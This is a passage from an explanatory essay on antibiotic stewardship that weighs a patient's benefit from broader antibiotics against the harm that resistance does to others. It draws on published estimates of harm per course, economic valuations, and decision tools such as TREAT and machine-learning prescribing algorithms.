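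The comparison with research is also imperfect because a patient with an infection, unlike a study volunteer, can decline the hospital's antibiotic policy only by going elsewhere. Rid, Littmann and Buyx say that every restriction programme they know of runs without consent. Because so little is known about the public benefits of restriction, they think it should impose only limited risk until there is better evidence.

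### A committee at work

Lambregts and colleagues turned these questions into a procedure for guideline writers. A committee first collects the facts, then weighs the interests of the patient, of all patients with the same condition and of society, now and in future. Finally, it checks whether the policy is practical and records which changes in the facts should lead it to reconsider the decision.

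They tested it on a Dutch hospital that treated sepsis with cefuroxime and gentamicin. Resistance to this combination had reached 8.8% among gram-negative bacteria in the blood, and the committee had to decide whether to switch all patients with sepsis to a carbapenem. Only 6.7% of these patients had gram-negative bacteria in their blood. The hospital would therefore have to give a carbapenem to about 170 patients to treat one more of them effectively. Based on the IDSA panel's odds ratio, this is roughly 1,500 courses for each death avoided if all the patients were in septic shock, and 3,500 if none were. The true figures would be lower, because some serious gram-negative infections do not show up in the blood.

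The procedure also led the committee to look for a better option. If doctors gave carbapenems only to patients with risk factors, such as recent antibiotic treatment, the first drug given would work for an estimated 95–99% of patients. The number treated for each extra success would fall from 170 to between 37 and 74. An individual doctor could not easily have found this compromise, because it depends on the hospital's records of many patients.

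The committee had almost no evidence, however, about the harm from resistance. Lambregts and colleagues call it "impossible to quantify" how much resistance routine use of the carbapenem would cause, though they expect some effect and perhaps infections that are harder to treat in the near future. A public health specialist attended the meetings, but no one separately represented future patients. A committee can make sure that someone raises those patients' interests, but it cannot weigh them well without an estimate of the harm.

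### The conflict that remains at the bedside

Doctors control access to antibiotics because choosing the right treatment takes training. Krockow and Tarrant (2019) explain in *The international dimensions of antimicrobial resistance* that rationing drugs was not the main purpose of that role. Lambregts and colleagues call it untenable to expect doctors to balance a patient's interests against society's in individual consultations.

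A policy lifts some of that burden, because the doctor no longer has to decide how many strangers' lives equal one patient's. A doctor who follows a fair rule that applies to everyone has not singled out this patient for a sacrifice. Patients with the same infection also get the same drug, regardless of their connections. A policy also deals with the problem in Colman and colleagues' game, where restraint works only if most doctors share it.

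Rules cover groups of patients, though, so the doctor still has to decide whether this patient belongs to the group. Trautner and colleagues warn that sepsis can be hard to define at the bedside. Doctors may lack the data for the formal score, and a common set of screening criteria also picks up many people who do not have sepsis. An uneasy doctor could record the ward patient as septic and order meropenem within the rules. A reviewer would struggle to see that the doctor had settled the conflict through the diagnosis.

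Software can also hide the trade-off. Leibovici and Paul later suggested that an explicit cost-benefit model inside a decision tool might spare clinicians from weighing it at the bedside. They had already helped to build such a tool, TREAT. This would help doctors, but if they don't know that the tool has set a balance, they may assume that its advice is simply the best for the patient. They could not then explain the advice honestly to the patient, or recognise someone for whom the balance is wrong.

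A written policy need not have this fault. In its guidance on complicated urinary infections without sepsis, the University of Nebraska Medical Center (UNMC) writes that "we balance efficacy with antimicrobial stewardship/toxicity", and gives the low death rate as the reason. A doctor could repeat that to the ward patient in plainer words. Doctors should also be free to depart from the policy when they learn something the committee could not have known, such as that the patient was recently treated for a resistant infection at another hospital. A general wish to be on the safe side is not a reason to depart from it, because the committee has already taken that into account.

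## How much harm one prescription does to other people

The marginal rule, the limits on risk and the Dutch committee's procedure all need an estimate of *h*, the harm that one prescription does to other people through resistance. To estimate it, researchers can compare countries that already use different amounts of antibiotics, because they can't trace one patient's bacteria from person to person through to a death, or run a trial that assigns whole countries to use more or less.

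In October 2026, Singer, Gleason and colleagues published the broadest comparison so far, *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption*. They combined test results for more than 30 million bacterial samples, collected in 114 countries between 2000 and 2018, with estimates of each country's use of seven classes of antibiotic. They estimate that if the world used 10% less of every class, about 38,000 fewer people a year would die because of resistance. That is about 3% of the 1.14 million deaths attributable to resistance, but only 0.50% of all deaths from bacterial disease. In sub-Saharan Africa, which has the highest death rate from bacterial disease, the reduction would be 0.34% of all deaths from bacterial disease there.

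### Elasticity, and the trouble with comparing countries

The 38,000 depends on elasticity, which here means the percentage change in the share of bacteria that resist a class of drug, divided by the percentage change in the use of that class. Quinolones had the highest elasticity, 0.53. A country that uses 10% more quinolones than an otherwise similar one tends to have a share of resistant bacteria about 5% higher, for instance 21% instead of 20%. The elasticity was 0.29 for penicillins, 0.23 for the other beta-lactams combined and 0.02 for tetracyclines. Singer and colleagues applied these figures to existing estimates of deaths from resistance to each class. For quinolones, a 10% cut in use reduces those deaths by 1 − 0.9^0.53, or 5.4%.

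Countries that use a lot of antibiotics also differ from others in wealth, sanitation and health care. Singer and colleagues adjusted for national income, the year and three summary measures built from World Bank health and population data. As a check, they also paired resistance to one class of drug with use of a different class. If heavy antibiotic use were only a sign of a weak health system, use of a different class should predict resistance about as well as use of the same class. In 26 of the 50 combinations of bacterium and drug with a positive elasticity, use of different classes gave a significantly lower elasticity, far more than expected by chance. So using a drug probably promotes resistance to that drug, although the check can't rule out every other difference between countries.

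Some countries don't fit the pattern. A study of 29 European countries, cited in *Agricultural Pesticide Exposure and Antimicrobial Resistance in Escherichia coli*, found low resistance despite high use in France, Belgium and Luxembourg, and the reverse in Bulgaria and Hungary. Resistance can also affect prescribing, since doctors who see a lot of resistance to one drug will switch to another. And a pattern across countries need not hold for the hospitals or patients within them. Statisticians call the mistake of assuming it does the ecological fallacy.

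The data are sparsest where resistance kills the most people. Rich countries supplied more than 27 million of the samples and sub-Saharan Africa about 70,000. The published uncertainty interval of 36,000 to 41,000 deaths is therefore much too narrow. Singer and colleagues' own scenarios range from 7,400 deaths, if the whole cut fell on the drugs with the lowest elasticity, to 110,000, if it fell on those with the highest.

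### A rough figure per course

Singer and colleagues give no figure for a single prescription, but we can work out a rough one. People used an estimated 49.3 billion daily doses of antibiotics in 2023 (Klein, Impalli and colleagues, 2024, *Global trends in antibiotic consumption during 2016–2023 and future projections through 2030*). A 10% cut would remove 4.93 billion, so 38,000 deaths works out at one for every 130,000 daily doses. If a course is seven to ten daily doses, that is one death per 13,000 to 18,500 courses. The calculations below use one per 15,000. The earlier illustration of the marginal rule used one death per 500 courses, a rate 30 times as high.

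Dividing one year's deaths by one year's courses accounts for the harm that comes later, as long as use and resistance are both steady. In that case, the number of deaths this year from courses taken in earlier years matches the number of later deaths that this year's courses will cause. The figure would be too low if resistance kept building up and never receded.

For the ward patient, one death per 15,000 courses probably overstates *h* in two ways. The figure is for taking a course rather than none, but the ward patient will get an antibiotic either way, so only the difference in harm between the two drugs counts. It also includes deaths among the people who took the antibiotics, which belong on the patient's side of the rule and count in full there, whatever weight the rule gives to strangers. Jamrozik and Heriot point out that studies can find a strong link between a person's own antibiotic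 use and resistance even where they find none across the population.

### The break-even risk for the ward patient

Suppose that 3% of patients like the one on the ward die when the first drug covers the infection, and that the odds of death are 1.6 times as high when it does not, close to the IDSA panel's figure of 1.56. The risk of death without coverage is then 4.7%, which is 1.7 percentage points higher. Suppose also that the standard drug always fails against a multidrug-resistant organism and the broader one always works. With a 6% risk of such an organism, choosing the standard drug leads to about one more death per 1,000 patients than choosing the broader one.

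The broader drug's expected benefit to the ward patient is about 15 times its expected harm to others. If strangers count as much as the patient (*w* = 1), the rule favours the broader drug once the risk of a resistant organism passes 0.4% (1/15,000 divided by 1.7%). The ward patient's risk is well above that. To choose the standard drug only to protect other people, a doctor would have to value a stranger's life at more than 15 times the patient's.

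This result is fragile, however. Each row of the table changes the assumptions named in it and leaves the others alone.

| Assumption | Risk above which the broader drug is better, at *w* = 1 |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.4% |
| Harm to others at the bottom of Singer and colleagues' range | 0.08% |
| Harm to others at the top of their range | 1.1% |
| Broader drug does eight times the average harm to others | 3.1% |
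| Missing coverage is half as dangerous | 0.8% |
| Side effects of the broader drug kill one more patient in 2,000 | 3.3% |
| Side effects of the broader drug kill one more patient in 1,000 | 6.2% |
| Years of life count instead of deaths, and the patient has ten left | 1.5% |
| The same, with 0.01 healthy years lost per course | 5.8% |

The patient's own side effects matter most. If the broader drug killed one more patient in 1,000, through harms such as kidney injury or *C. difficile*, that would cancel nearly all of the ward patient's gain from better coverage. The small harm to other people would then make the standard drug slightly better at *w* = 1. Jamrozik and Heriot note that an antibiotic's risks stay roughly fixed however doubtful its benefit, and that broader drugs do more damage to bystander bacteria. On the other assumptions here, side effects would have to kill about one patient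 in 600 for the INSPIRE trials' 10% threshold to make sense at *w* = 1. The threshold would also make sense if missing coverage added much less than 1.7 points of risk, and the IDSA panel could not rule out that it adds none.

Doctors can also correct a bad first choice. The 1.6 ratio already partly reflects this, because it comes from patients whose doctors could change the drug later. But a stable patient on a general ward has more time than someone with sepsis, so the table includes a row with half the danger. If the doctor instead starts with the broader drug and replaces it after four days, the patient has taken four daily doses, and the average harm falls to one death per 32,000 patients.

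#### Drugs that few people take

The average harm per dose across all antibiotics could be badly wrong for a last-resort drug. The harm per dose is roughly *ε* × *D* / *Q*, where *ε* is the elasticity, *D* is annual deaths from resistance to that class and *Q* is the number of doses people use. Singer and colleagues found an elasticity of 0.30 for carbapenems, against 0.02 to 0.10 for the newer cephalosporins. Carbapenems also have a small *Q*. In an invented example, if a class with an elasticity of 0.3 made up 1% of all antibiotic use and resistance to it killed 100,000 people a year, each dose would do about eight times the average harm.

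Giving the ward patient meropenem may do far more harm to others than giving cefepime. Even Singer and colleagues' upper estimate could miss this difference, because their main analysis puts carbapenems such as meropenem in the same extended-spectrum class as cephalosporins such as cefepime.

#### Spread within hospitals

Singer and colleagues pooled 14 studies of antibiotic use in hospitals and found elasticities generally close to zero. One might expect hospital prescriptions to do more harm than average, because resistant bacteria on a ward are close to people who are already ill. Singer and colleagues suggest that patients often bring resistant bacteria in from outside, so the hospital's own prescribing explains only part of the resistance there. The estimates are very uncertain, however. For beta-lactams other than penicillins, the interval ran from −0.26 to 0.42, which includes effects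 larger than the one they found across countries.

One hospital's results suggest a real effect. *Impact of an Antibiotic Stewardship Program* reports that total antibiotic use fell by 31% and quinolone use by 52% after a programme began in 2014. Resistance in *E. coli* to quinolones and two other types of drug had been rising, but began to fall within three months. Other changes at the hospital around 2014 could have contributed, and hospitals are more likely to publish encouraging results. The pooled studies don't justify assuming that the effect in hospitals is zero, but nobody has a good estimate of its size.

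#### Lives, years and illness

A count of deaths gives the same weight to the death of an 85-year-old and that of a newborn. Coefficient Giving's *Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026), a review by an American grant-maker, quotes a figure of 42.6 million disability-adjusted life years lost worldwide to resistance in 2021. This measure adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they spend ill, with each year of illness counted as less than a full year. The total works out at 37 years for each death attributable to resistance, which is high partly because so many of the dead are very young. Jamrozik and Heriot cite an estimate of more than 200,000 newborn deaths a year from resistant sepsis.

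At one death per 15,000 courses, each course costs other people about 22 hours of healthy life. If the ward patient has ten years left to live, the broader drug gains the patient nearly four days on average. That is four times the loss to others, compared with 15 times when counting deaths. Coefficient Giving assumes a larger loss of 0.01 years per course, or about three and a half days, and calls that slightly optimistic about the value of avoiding a course. With that loss, the two drugs are almost exactly even. So a choice unrelated to bacteria, whether a utilitarian tool should count lives or years, could decide which drug the ward patient gets.

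Nonfatal illness adds less to the harm than deaths do, at least in richer countries. The OECD estimated that eliminating resistance in 34 countries would save about 18% more disability-adjusted life years, which count both early death and ill health, than years of life alone.

#### The long run

Singer and colleagues' model is static, so it can't show how resistance would develop over decades. They think the number of deaths avoided could be nearer 20,000 if resistance falls less when use drops than it rises when use grows, and could be 74,000 if a fall in resistance leads to further falls.

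In *The evolution of antibiotic resistance in Europe, 1998–2019*, Emons, Blanquart and Lehtinen (2025) examined 887 combinations of bacterium, drug and country. Resistance was stable in 37% of them and levelling off in another 21%. The results support a model in which resistance rises at first and then settles at an intermediate level. If resistance only ever rose, as many people fear, the harm of each course would be almost endless. The findings therefore offer some reassurance about old drugs, but less about a new drug to which resistance is still in its early rise.

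Forecasts of future deaths don't change the estimate much either. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, forecasts 38.5 million deaths from resistance between 2025 and 2050 if past trends continue. That is about 1.5 million a year, roughly 30% more than in 2021. If the harm per course rose in proportion, there would be one death per 11,500 courses.

### Estimates in money

Several economists have put a price on the resistance that one prescription causes, and their answers differ by a factor of hundreds.

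Michaelidis, Fine and colleagues (2016), in *The hidden societal cost of antibiotic resistance per antibiotic prescribed*, estimated that each American outpatient prescription adds $13 to the cost of resistance, with a range of $3 to $95. They included the extra costs of hospital care, second-line drugs and stewardship, but not the value of the lives lost. They divided the hospital costs among all users of antibiotics, including farm animals, which received 80% of antibiotics by weight. This assumes that a kilogram given to animals harms people as much as a kilogram given to people. If animal use did no harm, the hospital cost per prescription would rise from $9 to about $44. When they assumed that broad drugs do twice the damage of narrow ones, the total cost was $17 for a broad prescription and $9 for a narrow one, so a doctor choosing between the two should count only the $8 difference.

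Shrestha, Cooper and colleagues (2018) did include deaths in their cost estimates in *Enumerating the economic cost of antimicrobial resistance per antibiotic consumed*. The estimates range from $0.30 per course of macrolides to $35 per course of glycopeptides (the class that includes vancomycin), both in Thailand. They treated the correlation between antibiotic use and resistance across 44 countries, which was 0.27 to 0.52 depending on the bacterium, as the share of the cost that human use causes. This is questionable, because a correlation measures how closely two things move together, which doesn't show how much of one is caused by the other.

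Shrestha and colleagues' estimates would also mislead a tool that used them to choose between drugs. In the US, they put the cost of resistance at $18.60 for a course of narrow-spectrum penicillin and $2.70 for a course of a carbapenem, mainly because a penicillin course contains more pills and because they assume carbapenems play no part in MRSA, the costliest resistant infection there. For each bacterium, they assign the same cost to every dose of every drug they hold responsible for resistance, so they add nothing for a carbapenem being a last resort. They also value a death by the national income lost, so an American's death counts about ten times as much as a Thai's, which no utilitarian who counts people equally could accept.

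*Anti-microbial Use in Animals* describes a German hospital study in which Kaier and Frank estimated that one daily dose of a second-generation cephalosporin costs other people about €5 through resistance, and one of a broader third-generation cephalosporin about €15. A ward doctor who chose the broader drug for a week would therefore add about €70 to the cost to others. Kaier and Frank also estimated the benefit of each litre of alcohol hand rub at €61, enough to offset about four daily doses of the broader drug.

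The highest estimate, £286 per prescription, comes from Oppong, Gill and Roy (2026), in *Cost-effectiveness of biofire assay for respiratory infection testing*. They took a forecast that resistance could cost the world economy $100 trillion over 35 years and divided the yearly loss by about 8 billion prescriptions. Allowing for causes of resistance other than human use lowers the estimate to £106. Most of the damage in the forecast hasn't happened yet, and the authors acknowledge that there is no consensus on how to make such estimates.

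The estimate of one death per 15,000 courses falls between these extremes. Shrestha and colleagues' method puts the cost of an American death at roughly $520,000, so this estimate works out to about $35 a course.

### What the numbers do to the four positions

Under the marginal rule, raising *w* from 0 to 1 raises the break-even risk by *h* / *c*, the harm to others divided by the benefit of coverage. On the figures above, this is 0.4 percentage points, however bad the side effects are. A doctor who cares only about the patient and a strict utilitarian would disagree only about patients whose risk falls within that band. If the broader drug does eight times the average harm, the band is about three points wide and their disagreement matters much more.

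This casts doubt on the scoring by Bolton and colleagues, who rated the harm to others "immensely negative" and expected it to dominate the sum. A utilitarian tool using these numbers would recommend the broader drug for the ward patient unless side effects made the total harm greater than the benefit. It would advise doctors to hold back mainly when the patient has almost nothing to gain or the drug is a last resort.

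Putting the present patient first usually does little harm to other people, which is some comfort to those who favor doing so. But that doesn't justify giving the patient absolute priority. Among patients with a 0.1% risk of a resistant organism and no side effects to worry about, the broader drug prevents one death per 58,000 treated and causes nearly four deaths among other people.

The view that good care and public health rarely conflict gains the most support, partly because the public's stake in one ordinary prescription is small, which is not a reason its defenders give. The two interests do diverge on the ward. The everyday waste that worries Johnson and colleagues also adds up. At one death per 130,000 daily doses, the 1.3 million excess days of antibiotics that Pouwels and colleagues counted in English general practice would cause about ten deaths, with little or no benefit to the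 patients who took the extra pills.

These numbers give policymakers reason to doubt some existing compromises. In the Dutch committee's case, avoiding one sepsis death would have taken 1,500 to 3,500 carbapenem courses. At *w* = 1, switching every patient to the carbapenem would have been right unless each course did more than about four to ten times the average harm, and the committee could not have known whether it did. Its plan to give the drug only to patients with risk factors is attractive because it needs far fewer courses to save each life, so whether the plan is right depends less on *h*.

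Policies also have to differ between countries. Singer and colleagues cite trials in low-income African settings where giving whole communities the antibiotic azithromycin cut deaths by 25% among infants and by 13–18% among young children. Resistance rose in the treated communities, but Singer and colleagues think the treatment probably saved more lives than would be lost to the added resistance.

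## How a tool can put a price on future resistance

The harm one prescription does to other people is hard to estimate, but software that compares antibiotics has to give it some value, because leaving it out sets it at zero. Traditional economic evaluations miss much of this harm, which Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) calls a major obstacle to better antibiotic use. TREAT, a decision tool that Israeli and Danish researchers began building in the late 1990s, assigns a dollar cost to the resistance each drug causes and subtracts it from the patient's expected benefit.

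### From a fever to a ranked list of drugs

*A Causal Probabilistic Network for Optimal Treatment of Bacterial Infections* (Leibovici, Fishman and colleagues, 2000) set out the design of TREAT. About 30% of patients with severe bacterial infections died, and doctors chose an inappropriate first treatment about a third of the time. An earlier tool had done better than doctors in a test, but it relied on them to identify the site of infection, which they got wrong in 20% of cases. TREAT infers the site itself.

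It does this with a causal probabilistic network, a map of causes and effects with probabilities attached to the links. For a urinary infection, the network starts with how often each of 12 bacteria infects people who match the patient on sex, catheter use and the kind of place where they fell ill. If the patient has recently taken antibiotics, it doubles the likelihood of *Pseudomonas*. It then adjusts all the probabilities for the patient's symptoms and test results. The network groups burning, urgency and pain because they tend to occur together, and counting each one separately would greatly exaggerate the evidence for an infection. A fever could come from the lungs as easily as the bladder, so the network weighs the possible sites against each other. White blood cells in the urine can make the bladder the more likely source.

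The network then uses hospital records of which drugs the likely bacteria resist to estimate coverage for each of 26 antibiotics, alone or in pairs. A pair covers less than one might expect because bacteria often carry resistance to several drugs on the same piece of DNA.

To turn coverage into years of life, TREAT multiplies the odds of surviving 30 days by 1.6 if the drug works. Suppose 70% of patients like this one would survive without coverage. Their odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Multiplying by 1.6 gives 3.73, which is a 78.9% chance of survival. If survivors live another ten years on average, coverage is worth about 0.89 years of life.

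Leibovici and colleagues value a year of life at $55,000, the cost of keeping a patient with kidney failure on dialysis for a year. For this patient, a drug that is ten percentage points more likely to work is therefore worth about $4,900 more. TREAT subtracts three costs:

*net gain* = $55,000 × *life-years gained* − (*purchase price* + *side effects* + *ecological cost*)

The tool recommends the option with the highest net gain, which can be no antibiotic at all. This applies the marginal rule in dollars and also counts what the hospital spends on drugs.

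### How the ecological cost changes the ranking

Leibovici and colleagues include future resistance among each drug's costs but do not derive a figure for it. In later work on TREAT, the ecological cost rises with the range of bacteria a drug covers. Assigning a higher cost to broader drugs is sensible, but the size of that cost is much harder to defend because economists' estimates differ by a factor of hundreds.

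The table applies TREAT's formula to the ward patient, who has ten years left to live and an extra 1.7% risk of death if the first drug does not work, so each percentage point of coverage is worth about $94. The coverage rates and costs are invented, and all dollar figures are relative to the standard drug. The ecological cost starts at $100 for the broader drug and $400 for the last-resort drug.

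| Drug | Coverage | Value of extra life-years | Purchase and side effects | Net gain if resistance is free | Net gain at the starting cost | Net gain at four times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | **$0** |
| Broader | 98% | $370 | $50 | $320 | **$220** | −$80 |
| Last-resort | 100% | $560 | $100 | **$460** | $60 | −$1,140 |

Each ecological cost ranks a different drug first, although the patient is the same. The first case resembles a rule that Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020) tested in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*. The rule simply picked the drug least likely to meet resistance, and it almost always chose a second-line drug.

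The benefit of effective treatment can outweigh the same ecological cost when the patient is sicker. In septic shock, where a drug that doesn't work against the infection adds about 11 deaths per 100 patients, each percentage point of coverage is worth around $600. The tool then ranks the last-resort drug first at the starting ecological cost, without giving less weight to other people.

TREAT's actual ecological costs are fairly high. Paul and Eliakim Raz, in *Choosing wisely antibiotic treatment to reduce futile therapy*, a project that ended in 2017, report an average of $920 for doctors' prescriptions and $346 for TREAT's recommendations. If a year of life was still worth $55,000, $920 is about six days of life. The previous section's rough estimate for an average course was 22 hours, or $136. Hospital drugs are broader than average, so the higher figure may be right. For the ward patient,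 if the broader drug's ecological cost exceeded the standard one's by $574, the gap between the two averages, it would cancel the entire $560 that perfect coverage is worth.

The ecological cost also combines an estimate of harm to other people with a moral judgement about how much that harm should count. A cost of $400 could mean that the designers expect $400 of harm and count it in full, or that they expect $800 and count it at half weight. Somebody who learns that the harm is smaller than expected would not know how to correct the figure. And if a hospital raised the value of a life-year to $110,000 but left the ecological cost alone, it would halve the weight on others, perhaps without noticing. A better tool would store the weight *w* and the harm *h* separately, with *h* in years of life, so that researchers could update *h* and policymakers could update *w*.

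### What happened when hospitals tried TREAT

The strongest evidence for TREAT comes from a 2006 trial by Paul and colleagues. It was cluster-randomised, meaning that whole groups of patients, such as wards, are assigned to a treatment or a comparison. Leibovici, Kariv and Paul (2013) report in *Long-term survival in patients included in a randomized controlled trial of TREAT* that doctors with access to TREAT chose an effective first drug more often and used fewer broad-spectrum antibiotics, and that their patients left hospital sooner. The trial was too small to show whether fewer patients died within a month.

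The follow-up covered 1,683 patients at one of the hospitals, Beilinson in Israel. After 180 days, 74% of the patients in the TREAT group were alive, compared with 71% of the others. If TREAT made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Survival was 77% among patients whose doctors followed the advice, a gap that chance is less likely to explain. But doctors may have overruled TREAT for their sickest patients, so the patients whose doctors followed it may have had better prospects anyway. The results give no sign that TREAT's restraint in prescribing reduced survival.

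Two smaller studies show that TREAT's balance between patient and public depends on what it is compared with. Kofoed, Zalounina and colleagues (2009), in *Performance of the TREAT decision support system*, applied it to past patients at a Copenhagen hospital where resistance was rare. TREAT's choices would have covered 86% of infections, while the doctors' choices covered 66%. Only 65 patients had a laboratory-confirmed infection, so the gap amounts to about 13 people. The ecological cost was no lower and TREAT recommended more antibiotic treatment overall, so in that hospital it would mainly have helped the patients.

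*Evaluation of the decision support system for antimicrobial treatment, TREAT* (2014) included 511 patients in an acute medical ward, 162 of them with a confirmed infection. In the part of the study that followed patients forward in time, TREAT's advice covered 68% of infections, compared with 62% for doctors and, at best, 77% for the local guidelines. TREAT's advice had a lower ecological cost than the guidelines, but its drugs were more expensive to buy.

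The study found no difference in deaths, but it was very unlikely to detect one as small as would be expected. With nine fewer patients covered per 100, the ward patient's figures imply one extra death per 650 infected patients, and the IDSA panel's figures for sepsis without shock imply one per 230. Whether that added risk is justified depends on how much resistance the lower ecological cost prevents. Some of the lost coverage may also have resulted from poor predictions, in which case some patients lost coverage with no benefit to anyone.

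TREAT later went into routine use at two Israeli hospitals, Beilinson in 2015 and Rambam in 2017. *The impact of a decision support treatment for antibiotic decisions*, by Leibovici, Paul and colleagues, compared patients before and after the tool's introduction. The share of confirmed infections that received appropriate treatment improved by 24% to 51%, deaths fell by 12%, and doctors moved from broader drugs to narrower ones. But doctors used TREAT less and less, until use was "almost nil" and the hospitals gave it up. The improvements are therefore harder to credit to the tool, because many patients in the "after" group may have had doctors who never opened it.

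Even a carefully chosen ecological cost can protect people only if doctors see the tool's advice. The researchers concluded that TREAT "failed with the users", and they wanted a faster system that let doctors enter data and prescribe in one place. In *AI driven decision support reduces antibiotic mismatches and inappropriate use*, Shapiro Ben David, Romano and colleagues describe a later tool, UTI Smart-Set, that puts resistance forecasts into the order form.

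### Pricing the last month of life

TREAT measures benefit in years of life, so its advice depends on how long the patient is likely to live. Paul and Eliakim Raz made this estimate more precise with a score that predicts the risk of dying within 30 days of something other than the infection. They developed it from the records of 11,884 elderly inpatients and tested it on two further groups. More than 80% of the time, the score gave a higher risk to a patient who went on to die than to one who did not.

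Suppose the ward patient has advanced cancer and about a month to live. The standard drug covers 94% of infections like this one, and coverage prevents 1.7 deaths per 100 patients. Compared with no treatment, the drug is worth $73 for this patient and about $8,800 for someone with ten years left. TREAT would recommend no antibiotic for this patient if the drug's purchase price, side effects and ecological cost added up to more than $73.

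With the score added, TREAT restricted treatment for 46 of 463 patients, and the average ecological cost fell from $346 to $284. If both averages refer to the same 463 patients, each restriction saved an average of about $620. If a year of life is valued at $55,000, that is equivalent to roughly four days of life for other people.

Doctors and the public could reasonably disagree about whether to accept that exchange. A month may matter far more than usual to a patient waiting for a child to fly home. Treatment can also relieve fever and pain, which a calculation based on survival leaves out. But a dying patient may not want another drip, and Millar's contractualism rules out antibiotics that will not change the outcome. However, the score only estimates whether a patient is dying. If doctors withhold treatment from someone who would have recovered with it, the patient's death will make the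 prediction look correct.

Hospital staff told Paul and Eliakim Raz that antibiotics at the end of life should be reserved the way invasive treatments are. In practice, 89% of the 413 patients who died within 30 days had received antibiotics. Their doctors did not know who would die, so the treatment was not necessarily futile in each case. Infectious disease experts who reviewed the advice were "more conservative" than the tool, which presumably means less willing to withhold treatment. Paul and Eliakim Raz recommend using TREAT but call for a public debate on antibiotics at the end of life. The debate should come first, because a hospital that uses the score has already adopted a position on the question.

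### A limit on risk instead of a price

Other researchers have avoided assigning a numerical value to future resistance. *A decision algorithm to promote outpatient antimicrobial stewardship* (Kanjilal, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool for women with uncomplicated urinary infections, who are generally much healthier than the ward patient. The tool considers two narrow first-line drugs and two broader second-line ones, both quinolones. A model estimates the probability that the bacteria resist each drug, and the algorithm recommends the narrowest drug whose risk of failure is below a set limit.

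Kanjilal told MIT News that the researchers can ask a doctor "what specific probability of treatment failure they're willing to risk" to reduce second-line use by a given amount. HIT Consultant (2020) suggests that a doctor might accept a 10% risk for a urinary infection, where life-threatening consequences are extremely unlikely. The ward patient's 6% is below that limit, so a tool with the same rule would recommend the standard drug. But the researchers had not tested their tool on complicated infections.

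On the records of 3,629 women, the algorithm chose a second-line drug 67% less often than doctors had. It also chose a drug that the bacteria resisted in 9.8% of cases, 18% less often than doctors, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers create algorithm to improve antibiotic UTI treatment*. Doctors who followed national guidelines perfectly would have chosen such a drug in 10.7% of cases, so they could have avoided most of these extra mismatches without machine learning.

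An average improvement can still leave some patients worse off. In 1,157 cases, the algorithm replaced a doctor's second-line drug with a first-line one. The first-line drug would have worked in 92% of these cases but failed for 91 women, many of whom would have done better with their doctor's choice. The overall failure rate still fell because the algorithm also corrected 183 of the 392 cases in which a doctor had picked a first-line drug that didn't work.

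A later study, *Use of Machine Learning to Assess the Management of Uncomplicated Urinary Tract* (Jones, Shih and colleagues, 2025), gives some reassurance about relying on first-line drugs. It compared them with quinolones and another class of antibiotic. ContagionLive (2025) reports that the first-line drugs remained the best choice and that side effects were similar.

Boominathan and colleagues, who include Kanjilal, tried a price and a limit on the same patients. In the version with a price, a drug's score is

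*r* = *ω* × *Y* + (1 − *ω*) × (1 − *C*)

where *Y* is the probability that the drug works, *C* is 1 for a second-line drug and 0 for a first-line one, and *ω* is the weight on coverage. The second-line drug wins only if it raises the chance of coverage by more than (1 − *ω*)/*ω*. In one of their examples *ω* is 0.88, so the second-line drug must be at least 13.6 percentage points more likely to work. In another it is 0.92 and the required difference is 8.7 points.

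| Who or what chooses | Bacteria resist the drug | Second-line drug used |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 11.9% | 33.6% |
| Limit, set to favour coverage | 8.9% | 33.1% |
| Price, set to favour coverage | 9.0% | 28.2% |
| Limit, set to favour restraint | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Price, set to favour restraint | 10.8% | 1.0% |

Both methods did better than doctors on both measures. A hospital could therefore nearly stop using quinolones for these women and still treat slightly more of them effectively. This supports the view that good care and public health rarely conflict, at least when the starting point is current practice.

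The conflict returns when the hospital must choose a setting for the tool. With the limit, moving from restraint to coverage spares two women in 100 a drug that doesn't work, but it uses 32 more second-line courses, or about 16 for each woman spared. At 22 hours of healthy life per course, 16 courses take about two weeks of healthy life from other people. That estimate may be too high, because the first-line drug the women would otherwise take also does some harm, although quinolones had the highest elasticity in Singer and colleagues' comparison. A woman given a drug that doesn't work usually has a few more days of symptoms and needs a second prescription. Restraint looks like the better setting here, even if strangers count for much less than the patient.

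### Learning from a simulated ward

TREAT and Kanjilal's algorithm evaluate each prescription separately. Neither accounts for how following its advice for years would change the bacteria that doctors have to treat. Lee and Liu (2026) modelled this effect in *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward*. Reinforcement learning is a method in which software tries many actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher score. Their software prescribed one of three imaginary drugs to 200 simulated patients for 30 days, while susceptible and resistant bacteria competed inside each patient and spread from patient to patient.

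The score rewards falling bacterial numbers and subtracts penalties for resistance, cost and patients who aren't cured. The resistance penalty is

*η* × (*ρ*ᵢ + 20 × *ρ*ₚ²)

where *ρ*ᵢ is the share of resistant bacteria in the patient, *ρ*ₚ is the average share across the ward, and *η* sets the overall size of the penalty. Because the ward's share is squared, a small further rise costs five times as much when the share is 50% as when it is 10%. TREAT could use something similar, with an ecological cost that rises as resistance to a drug becomes more common.

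By the end of the 30 days, the average resistant share was 48% under the trained software and 63% under random prescribing. The cure rates were 48% and 33%, respectively. Random prescribing is a very weak baseline, but Lee and Liu also compared trained versions with two simple rules, one that matched the drug to the severity of the illness and one that banned the broadest drug. Those versions did better than both rules on both measures.

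The software chose the broadest drug 57% of the time, compared with 34% for random prescribing. It gave that drug to almost all severe cases and the narrowest drug to about 97% of mild ones. Lee and Liu had largely built this pattern into the score, which added 15 points for giving the broadest drug to a severe case and deducted 80 for giving it to a mild one, a deduction so large that it works more like a ban than a penalty to be weighed against the drug's benefits.

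When the resistance penalty was at its highest setting, *η* = 3.5, the software nearly stopped using the broadest drug, and the ward ended up with more resistance and fewer cures than at the lower settings. Lee and Liu suggest that patients without an effective drug stayed infectious for longer and spread resistant bacteria. If so, a very high penalty meant to protect other people could harm them. But Lee and Liu trained the software only once at each setting, so the bad result may have been an unlucky run, and they have not checked the model against any real hospital. The result is still a reason to test a high penalty before adopting it.

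### The duties behind a price and a limit

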